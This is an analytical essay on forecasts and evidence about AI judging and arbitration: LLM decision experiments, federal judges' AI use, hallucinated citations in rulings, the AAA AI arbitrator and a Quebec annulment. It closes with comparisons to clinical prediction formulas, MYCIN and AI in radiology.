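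A model's stated reasons may not be what led to its decision. The war crimes appeal suggests that the same is true of judges. The judges in that case seem to have favoured the sympathetic defendant, but none of them wrote that they had.

He also argued that models learn the "official story" of judging from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. That would explain why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro follow the law so strictly, but not why GPT-4o and both Llama models tended to avoid the damages cap, as the judges did. In seven of the 21 wrong decisions that Posner and Saran examined, GPT-4o mentioned the cap as a reason, which none of the judges did in the same situation. Legal texts evidently contain some of the judges' sense of fairness, and developers may be able to bring it out in their models.

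Posner asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In the earlier paper, he and Saran reasoned that GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as students did, and that students are worse judges than professionals, so GPT-4o must be worse too. This doesn't follow, because students may be worse at assessing witnesses, running a trial or knowing when a brief is misleading, and the experiment tested none of these. On the one question it did test, the students may have been right. The comparison also fits newer models less well. GPT-4o's rate of upholding convictions differed from the students' by an average of 11 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro's differed from the students' by 33 and from the judges' by even more.

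His remaining reason is more convincing. Judges belong to an institution in which courts review each other's decisions and elected politicians influence who is appointed. People who dislike a court's decisions can campaign for different judges, and they may refuse to give that up for a machine, however well it reasons. This supports his forecast for senior courts, but it is a weaker argument for small claims, where few people know or care who appointed the judge. The earlier paper allows for AI to decide low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules, if human judges can review the results.

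Posner also said that when a case is close enough to be a coin flip, he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". No experiment could refute this preference, but the work of Suttle and Lillis gives it some support. In a close case, a model's choice may depend on whose argument came first, and nothing in its opinion would reveal this.

### Old claims about what machines could not do

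From Loevinger's 1949 article to the expert systems of the 1980s, the main obstacle was that a person had to put a case into terms a machine could use. GPT-5 read the findings, briefs and precedents as lawyers would and identified the relevant facts without help. It did this under both South Dakota's loosely worded standard and Wyoming's rule. A machine therefore no longer needs a person to translate the facts before it can apply law to them, at least when somebody has written the facts down.

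A philosophical version of the claim has held up better. Volokh quotes a 2014 paper by Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, who found it hard to imagine an AI as a true participant in following rules, because it has no childhood or social life to give the rules their meaning. GPT-5's 100 correct decisions in Wyoming refute them if they meant that a machine could not reliably reach the result a rule requires, but they may have meant that reaching the right result is not the same as following a rule, which no experiment could settle. Volokh thinks the distinction makes no practical difference. He imagines one machine judge that applies programmed rules and another that generates millions of opinions and picks the one that best fits the precedents, and he would appoint whichever wrote the more persuasive opinions.

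None of these studies tested whether a language model can determine the truth about events in the world, which D'Amato said no computer then envisaged could do. Posner and Saran gave their models facts that a court had found or the parties had agreed on, and Suttle and Lillis supplied summaries. The Polish cases came closest, because the models had to weigh conflicting evidence, but the models read only a short written account, and nobody checked their ratings against what the defendant had really done.

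## Language models in the work of judges and arbitrators

Chief Justice Roberts predicted in 2023 that human judges would be around for a while, and predicted "with equal confidence" that AI would significantly affect judicial work, particularly in trial courts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chief Justice Roberts Touts AI in Annual Report Avoiding Ethics* (2023). The first prediction is too vague to score. The second is also vague, but there is now some evidence of how much judges use AI.

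### How many federal judges use AI

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. The survey took place in late 2025 (LawSites, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 2026), and 112 judges (22.3%) replied. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

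With 112 replies, chance alone could move the 60% figure by about nine percentage points either way. Who chose to reply matters more, because judges interested in AI were probably more likely to answer a survey about it. If none of the 390 who didn't reply had ever used AI, the true share in the sample would be only about 14%. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on those judges. Some judges may also have been reluctant to admit using AI, since two of their colleagues had just had to explain faulty rulings to the Senate.

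Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that federal judges and their staff used AI mostly for legal research, and that a third of the judges allowed their staff to use it. They were more likely to use products made for lawyers than general chatbots, according to ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*. Those products search a legal database before they answer, which makes invented cases less likely. But a 2025 study of the two leading products still found hallucinations "at significant levels", according to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026). The products' makers say the current versions are much better.

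Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and one of the survey's authors, had an AI tool draft findings of fact in a case after he had released his order. He estimated that a judge could produce a checked draft this way in two months instead of ten, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. The estimate may be optimistic, because he had just decided the case and could check the draft much faster than a judge new to the evidence.

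The second half of Roberts's forecast is also impossible to score, because its wording fits two readings. He may have meant that most judges would try AI in their work, which the survey suggests happened within two years. Or he may have meant that AI would change how judges ordinarily reach and write their decisions. That hadn't happened by late 2025, when more than three-quarters of the judges who replied used AI less than once a week or never. He was right about the direction of change. The survey's headline figures combine trial and appeals judges, so they don't test his claim that trial courts would change most.

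### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

The best-known argument for letting judges consult chatbots came from Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, in 2024. His court had to decide whether an insurance policy covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. The answer depended partly on whether the installation was "landscaping". Newsom is a textualist, so he tries to apply the ordinary meaning of a text's words. Dictionaries didn't help much. The trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him in photographs, but he distrusted that impression.

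Feiner recounts that he then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". ChatGPT defined it as changing the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, which matched his own impression. He also asked ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, then called Bard, whether installing an in-ground trampoline could count as landscaping. ChatGPT said yes, while Bard listed the conditions under which it would. The court decided the case on other grounds.

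Newsom wrote a separate opinion making what he called a "modest proposal". He argued that judges could use chatbots as one source among several for the ordinary meaning of words, because the models have learned from so much everyday writing. He said judges should publish their questions and the answers. He pointed out that judges who rely on dictionaries also have to choose between definitions, and seldom explain their choice.

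Daniel Ho of Stanford and Peter Henderson of Princeton led a team that examined this idea. Ho objects that Newsom treated a chatbot as "a lookup engine for American English". After a model's initial training on text, its developers tune it with the help of human raters, whose habits of speech can affect its answers. People suspect that this is why ChatGPT used the word "delve" so often. The training text may also contain foreign law, which some Supreme Court justices refuse to use in interpreting the Constitution, or reflect how educated writers use a word more than how most people do. A judge can't tell from the answer alone whether any of these things affected it.

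Newsom returned to the subject in a second opinion some months later. He had been "spooked" to find that a model could answer the same question in slightly different ways, but he decided this was reassuring because people also vary in how they describe a word. That argument is weak, because differences between people show how a community uses a word, whereas differences between runs of one model partly reflect random choices in how it generates text. A survey of a few hundred homeowners would measure ordinary meaning directly, though it would cost more than asking a chatbot.

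His suggestion that judges publish their questions is much better. The losing side could then try a different wording and show an appeal court if the answer changes. If the judge in the tile case asked a chatbot what "workmanlike" means without disclosing it, the contractor could not challenge the answer.

In a review summarised by Feiner, Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen found that judges or their staff also use language models in ways that attract less attention, to build a timeline of a case or search through exhibits. They consider these uses fairly low-risk, but think it is riskier to rely on AI for translation, legal analysis or predicting how a case will end.

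### Two rulings that judges took back

In July 2025 two federal trial judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a shareholder lawsuit. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in education. The state's attorney general then asked him to explain publicly what had gone wrong, and attached a copy of the original order to her filing to keep it on the public record, The Washington Times (2025) reported in August.

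In October both judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI. A law clerk in Wingate's office had used the search tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research. Both judges said their offices had issued the drafts before completing the usual checks.

Judges can also adopt AI's mistakes without using it themselves. *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes a Georgia case in which a trial judge sided with a party who had apparently relied on invented precedents. An appeals court vacated the order. Busy trial judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side's lawyer, a practice that predates language models.

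By August 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected nearly 250 court cases involving AI hallucinations, and only four involved judges' rulings, The Washington Times reported. The true share involving rulings may be somewhat higher, because judges check what lawyers file, while usually only the losing side has a reason to check a ruling. A judge's mistake also has worse consequences than a lawyer's, because it becomes law once the judge signs the order, as the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel told Axios (*May (A)I approach the bench?*, 2026).

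### How the AI arbitrator works

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to let someone else decide their dispute. The decision, called an award, usually binds them. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit, handles more than half a million cases a year. In September 2025 it announced in *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) that it would release an "AI arbitrator" in November. It did so on 3 November, so the forecast is marked "met".

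At first the service covered only construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator could decide from documents. The tile case might just about qualify if both sides put their witnesses' evidence in writing. It would go through the following steps, which combine Feiner's account with the one on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page:

1. **Consent.** The contractor and the customer both agree to use the service. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
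2. **Submissions.** Each side uploads its position, its evidence and the law it relies on.
3. **Summary and correction.** The program lists the claims and the evidence for each, and prepares a timeline. The contractor can point out that it has missed a witness's statement about the leaking pipe.
4. **Issues.** The program lists the questions that the case depends on, such as whether "workmanlike" required him to check for damp. A human arbitrator, who can also see the parties' corrections, edits or approves the list.
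5. **Analysis.** The program analyses the issues one at a time, and the arbitrator can comment on each.
6. **Draft award.** The program drafts a decision with reasons. The arbitrator revises it if necessary, then signs and issues it.

The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. The customer would therefore know how the program interpreted his argument, but not which of the two, the program or the arbitrator, rejected it.

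The system runs on OpenAI's models. It divides the work among about 20 AI agents, some of which read the claims while others reason about the issues or draft the award, according to Bridget McCormack, then the association's chief executive, in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Experts also labelled examples for it (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The agents use handbooks where human arbitrators explain how they evaluate different parts of a case. A language model can use these written explanations more or less as they stand, whereas the builders of the Latent Damage System had to turn one expert's knowledge into explicit rules.

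McCormack used to be chief justice of Michigan, where she reviewed about 2,000 requests for appeal a year. She says lower courts often ignored one of the issues a party had raised. A program that has to address every issue on a list avoids that mistake if the list is complete. She also thinks people accept an unfavorable decision more easily when they can see that somebody has understood their case. Courts don't usually have the resources to ask each side "Did I get that right?" before deciding, but software can do so cheaply.

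The association is more cautious about facts that depend on a witness's honesty. The program can read written testimony, but it doesn't watch witnesses to judge whether they are lying. If the parties find they need live testimony, McCormack expects the human arbitrator to take over. She would also keep criminal cases and cases against the government in public courts.

### Savings without awards

The American Arbitration Association says that cases cost 35% to 45% less and finish 20% to 25% sooner. Its current page attributes savings of this size to "early results". But its information sheet from October, before the launch, already gave the same time saving and a cost saving of at least 35% (American Arbitration Association, 2025), so the figures must have started as projections or test results.

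The projections are also not quite consistent. The association told Feiner that a human arbitrator typically takes 60 to 75 days on such a case, and that the new service should take 30 to 45. If both ends of the range drop by 30 days, the service cuts the time by 40% to 50%, about twice the reduction the association advertises.

Few parties used the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator at first. The association handles hundreds of documents-only construction cases a year, its chief operating officer, Frank Rossi, said in the association's podcast episode *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*. But the AI arbitrator had one case when The Verge spoke to McCormack in early 2026, and it had not issued an award by March, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

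The need for consent explains much of this. Hardly any contracts named the service yet, so both sides had to agree to use it after their dispute had begun. A party that owes money may be happy to let the dispute drag on. McCormack made this point about hospitals and insurers, and it also applies to a customer with an unpaid bill. Rossi doubted that anybody wanted the first award.

The association has since opened the service to commercial disputes, as it said it would. Its page still does not give the number of cases decided or how often human arbitrators change the draft. Without the number of cases, outsiders cannot check the projected savings, so that projection remains unassessed. The rate of changes would be more useful for judging who is making the decisions.

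The association has also introduced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding estimate of the result. That party doesn't need the other side's consent to use it, so it may spread faster. D'Amato imagined lawyers using his computer judge in much the same way.

### An award built on invented cases

A Quebec court annulled the award of an arbitrator who had used AI without telling anyone. A care provider had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for services between 2019 and 2022, according to Gleiss Lutz. Their agreement required notice of any dispute within 90 days. Blakes' *When AI Hallucinates the Law* explains that the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice came three years after the dispute arose. Every legal source he cited was an AI hallucination, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation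 to AI* (2026).

The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026. Mayer Brown calls this the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reported that the parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the court annulled the award because the procedure had been unfair. The parties had chosen a person to hear them and decide, and he couldn't hand that responsibility to anyone or anything else. The arbitrator's result may still well have been right. The court held that an error of law was no reason to annul an award and that the 90-day limit was valid in any case, so the new arbitrator could dismiss the same claim for the same reason.

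The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that an award may stand if AI played a minimal or secondary part. The invented sources were the evidence that the arbitrator had relied on AI, but they don't show whether he reached his decision before using it. He might have read the contract, seen that the notice had missed the deadline, and only then asked a chatbot for cases to cite. Another arbitrator could let a model decide everything, check that the citations were real, and leave no evidence of it. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect this.

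American courts have yet to answer the same question. In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.*, a man asked a federal court in California to set aside an award partly because he believed that AI had drafted it. The court dismissed his petition for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards*. California lawmakers have considered banning arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

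### Suing the judge

A litigant who suspects a judge of relying on AI is even less likely to win damages. A lawyer named Phillips, representing himself, sued Nevada state judge Mari Parlade in federal court, alleging that she had used AI to decide motions he had filed in a family case. He argued that she had illegally delegated her decision and denied him a fair tribunal. The court dismissed the suit for good on 12 August 2026, FindLaw reports.

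Judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts unless they clearly had no jurisdiction at all. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) sets out the test for a judicial act. A court asks whether judges normally perform such an act, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether the complaint arises from dealing with the judge in her official role. Deciding a motion easily meets this test. Phillips alleged that the judge had relied "wholly" on AI, but how she reached the decision did not affect her immunity.

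The ruling doesn't establish that Parlade used AI or that doing so would have been proper. Immunity protects the judge from personally paying damages, but a litigant can still appeal the decision. An appeal usually depends on finding something wrong with the result or the reasons, so if both look sound, the litigant faces the same problem as in Quebec.

### Rules about using AI to judge

American federal courts have guidance on AI but no binding national rule on how judges may use it. The guidance advises judges to review everything AI produces and to be wary of delegating "core judicial functions", such as deciding cases, according to The Washington Times (2025). It recommends only that they consider disclosing their use of AI, so it would not prevent the quiet reliance that Posner predicts.

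In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft rule of evidence on AI for comment. Under the rule, a party offering a machine's output without an expert witness would have to show that the output meets the reliability standard for expert testimony. The draft has not taken effect, and it would cover only the parties' evidence, leaving judges' own use of AI no more restricted than before.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as "high-risk" if it is meant to help a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The same applies to arbitration when the result has legal effects for the parties, so a European version of the AI arbitrator would very probably count as high-risk. Software that only does supporting tasks, such as Estonia's program for removing personal details from judgments, would not. The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges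 but that a human must make the final decision.

A company that supplies a high-risk system has to manage its risks, ensure that it keeps records and design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to override its output and stay aware that they may be trusting it too readily. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems of this kind, until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

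### When review becomes a formality

All of these safeguards depend on a person actually checking the machine's work. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* says that its human arbitrators bring judgment and take responsibility for the award. They may do so in every case, but the service saves money largely because the arbitrator starts from summaries instead of working through hundreds of pages. An arbitrator who reads the whole file will catch more mistakes but save less money. If the association pays arbitrators for less time, or expects them to handle more cases, it will push them to rely on the summaries.

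In Michigan, nearly half of the benefit fraud findings with some staff involvement turned out to be mistaken, often because employees had started from the computer's averages. An arbitrator who starts from a language model's timeline that omits a document could be misled in much the same way, although the parties have had a chance to notice the omission.

If arbitrators change few of a program's drafts, the drafts may be excellent, or the arbitrators may not be reading them. Volokh would let a program decide cases once judges hardly ever needed to change its drafts. That test is sensible as long as judges are still checking the drafts carefully, but they have less reason to check as the drafts improve.

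The association told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI's decision as with another human's. That claim provides a useful benchmark for checking whether the AI's draft influences arbitrators. If two arbitrators working independently would disagree about the winner in 15 of every 100 cases, and the association is right, arbitrators who make up their own minds should also reject the AI's proposed winner in about 15. If they reject it in only two, the draft is probably influencing them.

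In a close case, an arbitrator might leave a program's reasonable draft alone even if she would have decided the case differently. She would then be reviewing the program's decision, the way appeals courts review many trial decisions, while the parties believe she is making her own.

Researchers could use practice cases to measure directly how much drafts influence arbitrators. They could give one group a draft in which the contractor wins and a second group an equally well-written draft in which the customer wins. Language models can easily write both. If nearly all the arbitrators sign the draft they receive, their review has little effect on the result. A third group could decide without a draft, as in the Dane County trial, to show how often arbitrators would have reached the same result anyway.

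Researchers could test whether arbitrators catch mistakes by putting an invented precedent or a wrong date into 20 of 200 practice drafts and counting how many of the 20 the arbitrators find. Arbitrators who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so the count would be an upper limit on how well they do in real cases.

The other evidence is less informative. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* suggests that users track the length and cost of cases, the quality of awards and how often parties challenge them. Challenges are a poor guide, since a court won't usually set aside an award merely because it gets the law wrong. McCormack told The Verge that a law professor, John Choi, had tested the system against human arbitrators with "excellent" results, which the association planned to publish. Such a comparison could persuade some doubters, such as a commenter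 on the website of ACR-GNY, a New York dispute-resolution group, who wanted to see AI and human arbitrators consider many of the same cases before trusting the AI. But the comparison would measure the quality of the program's drafts, not how carefully people check them.

The association could collect better evidence inexpensively. The AI arbitrator already presents each issue to the human arbitrator on a screen, so the association could record which documents she opens, how long she spends on each issue and what she changes. These records wouldn't prove that she had read the documents she opened, but they could reveal awards she had not reviewed, such as a forty-page award she signed after four minutes without opening any of the evidence.

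## The same kind of forecast in medicine

Machines may have taken over so little of judging because people disagree about which legal decisions are correct, and because a decision needs legal authority before it binds anyone. Medicine has less of the first problem and almost none of the second, since a diagnosis binds nobody. If these were the main obstacles, machines should have taken over medical judgment much faster than legal judgment.

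### Formulas against clinicians

Researchers were comparing professionals with formulas before there were computers. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Burgess. He listed 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case, much as later bail scores add up points. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every case.

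In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of a formula. The professionals weighed the information in their heads, while the formula combined the facts in a fixed way. The formula did at least as well in every study, once a statistical error in one of them was corrected.

In an example from 1941, a 30-item scale and the psychiatric staff each predicted how well schizophrenia patients would respond to electroshock treatment. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the staff about 45%. But several of the scale's items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient, so the scale replaced only the last step, combining those impressions into a prediction. D'Amato's computer judge would likewise have relied on people to find the facts.

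William Grove and four colleagues later gathered 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole and business failure, and published the full analysis in 2000. By Grove and Meehl's count, formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies and professionals in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A gap such as 60% against 50% counted as clear. In most of the studies, the professionals had all the information the formula used, and more. The eight studies in which professionals were clearly more accurate had nothing obvious in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference.

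Part of the explanation is that people don't apply their own methods consistently. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated 29 clinicians as they classified patients as psychotic or neurotic, and each formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The model that imitated New York's bail judges outperformed them too.

The evidence had little effect on practice, and in 1996 most professionals still relied on their own judgment. It is hard to attribute this to an unfair argument by Meehl, because *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, describes his analysis of clinical reasoning as meticulous and even-handed. Anyone who expected the evidence to persuade clinicians to switch to formulas would have been wrong for at least four decades, though Meehl himself did not forecast that they would switch.

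By 1996 Meehl and Grove had less patience with the objections. Some clinicians said their goal was to understand patients, not to predict what they would do. Grove and Meehl called this argument immoral, because somebody was paying the clinician to make a good decision. The objection is much stronger in a courtroom, where a correct prediction is not enough.

Others objected that formulas go out of date as the world changes. Grove and Meehl replied that a clinician's experience also goes out of date, and that researchers can recheck a formula. This is a good answer in medicine, where a diagnosis doesn't change the disease, but it works less well for courts, whose rulings can change the law, as Kort found after *Gideon*.

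### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, the antibiotics program that Moor had pointed to, dealt with serious infections and often had to recommend a drug before the laboratory had identified the organism. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and others built it at Stanford in the 1970s. Buchanan had wanted lawyers to articulate their methods, and the medical specialists articulated theirs as about 200 rules at first and almost 500 by 1978.

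Most of the rules carried a number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives several in plain English. Three of MYCIN's rules, slightly shortened, show how they fitted together:

1. If the organism is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and is "gram-negative" (a result of a standard staining test), there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides.
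2. If it is bacteroides, choose from clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99), erythromycin (0.57) and two weaker options.
3. If the patient has meningitis, rule out clindamycin and erythromycin.

For a meningitis patient with this organism, chloramphenicol stays at the top of the list unless another rule excludes it. Like the British Nationality Act program, MYCIN worked backwards from its goal and could show the user the rule behind each question.

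### How MYCIN scored

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors in a test much like the one Volokh proposed for machine judges forty years later. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment for ten hard meningitis cases. The tenth prescription for each case was the one the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from outside Stanford then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them. The table shows five of the ten prescribers.

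| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where a treatable infection was missed |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so it is safer to call the result a tie. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%.

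The two measures in the table rank the specialists differently. The lowest-rated specialist never missed a treatable infection, while the highest-rated one did. The raters also disagreed among themselves. In one case MYCIN prescribed only penicillin. Four raters would have done the same, and the other four rejected it because they wanted a second drug as well. So doctors also disagree about the right answer, but they can find out afterwards which organism the patient had. Volokh's panel of retired judges would have only ratings, like those in the table's first column.

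MYCIN worked from written case summaries that a person had prepared from hospital records. GPT-5 had the same advantage in the road accident case.

### Why doctors never used it

The builders intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978, a year before Yu and colleagues published the favourable results. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the builders' book about the project, gives their reasons.

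A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and the number grew as the builders added rules. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building. A doctor couldn't enter the fact she thought most important until the question about it came up. Phoning a specialist was easier. The program also needed a type of computer that research laboratories had and hospitals didn't, and it covered too few diseases to justify buying one.

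Liability and pride mattered too. A doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be negligent, so the builders thought she would need to follow the program's reasoning before acting on its advice. They had also chosen a problem that doctors were known to handle badly, because they thought a proven need and a program that met it would be enough to get doctors to use it. "In retrospect, that was naive," they wrote. Doctors at a teaching hospital might not need the help or, if they did, might not want it.

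They hoped to build a system that hospitals and private practices would use. If that hope counts as an adoption forecast, its rating is "not met". The Latent Damage System had a similar outcome, although its builders did get it onto the market.

### Hinton and the radiologists

The most famous forecast about medical judgment came from Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples and underlies most current AI. He made it in Toronto, at the 2016 Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though "it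 might be ten".

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling at the time. Programs had recently become much better at recognising images, and Hinton expected them to be trained on far more scans than any radiologist could see. Gans separates the prediction from the advice to stop training radiologists, a useful distinction because either could be wrong even if the other were right.

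The advice was bad. At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, the number of radiologists has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply to grow by 26% over 30 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, which suggests that hospitals still need them. New radiologists in the United States train for about five years after medical school, so hospitals that took the advice would have started running short of new radiologists at about the time Hinton's first deadline passed.

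Some of the evidence people cite against Hinton's forecast is weaker. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) marks the forecast's tenth anniversary by citing a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's forecast was about interpreting the images.

None of these job figures tests Hinton's prediction either, because it was about capability. The five-year forecast is still marked "not met" on the evidence about capability. About five years after he made it, SIIM, a society for specialists in medical imaging software, wrote that fully autonomous AI needed much more work. Full autonomy is a higher standard than reading scans better than radiologists, but Hinton has since conceded that his timeline was too short. His "might be ten" can't be scored, like other forecasts with "might" in them.

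The strongest later evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden with more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, a program rated every scan for risk, and only the riskiest were read by two radiologists. In results published in 2025, this group's radiologists did about 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but further results in 2026 showed that women in the AI group were no more likely to have a cancer diagnosed between screenings.

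At least one radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so the trial shows that a radiologist with a program can do better than two radiologists, but not how well the program would have done alone. If programs working alone have overtaken radiologists at reading scans in general, Hinton's mark should change to "met late".

### Reading scans and doing the job

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had thought too narrowly about image analysis and had been wrong about the speed but right about the direction. According to The Decoder, he now says AI is making radiologists more accurate and "a whole lot more efficient". Remus and Levy found a similar mistake in forecasts about lawyers, which treated document review as a large part of the job.

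Even the revised claim is only partly right so far. Potretzke, a Mayo Clinic radiologist, saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with a tool she helped develop, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). But Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says programs that detect abnormalities and sort urgent cases can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to find out which detections are false. *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News) quoted him in July 2026, nearly ten years after Hinton's talk. Whether a tool saves time seems to depend on whether it finishes a piece of work or gives the radiologist more to check.

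Doctors also have to be able to check the programs' work. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, notes that some AI programs now write preliminary interpretations, and warns that trainees can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Jomati saw a similar problem for law firms. A hospital that automates the reading of easy scans may therefore save money for years before it finds that fewer of its doctors can supervise the program.

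### Checkable answers and legal authority

MASAI is the clearest example of why AI's performance is easier to check in medicine than in law. The researchers could count cancers, including those that appeared later, rather than ask a panel whose reading was more persuasive. A trial of an AI judge could measure cost, delay and how often appeal courts reversed its decisions, but an appeal court's opinion is another legal judgment. Arguments about whether a machine has overtaken judges will probably last much longer than the same arguments about radiologists.

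Being able to check a program's answers speeds up its adoption less than one might expect. Clinicians could see the results of Meehl's comparisons but mostly didn't change their practice, while Michigan and Australia automated decisions about benefits without good evidence that their programs were accurate. Fear of being sued should hold back judges less than doctors, because a doctor who relies on a bad program may be personally liable, while an American judge is immune from claims for damages.

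Automation requires a different kind of public authority in law than in medicine. A hospital can start using a program once regulators allow its sale, and a patient who distrusts the result can ask for another opinion. A court can't let a program issue binding orders unless a law permits it, and the losing party can't choose another court. Full automation is therefore slower to reach courts, but it would also happen more suddenly, because one statute could apply to every small claim in a country on the same day, whereas MYCIN's builders would have had to persuade doctors one at a time.
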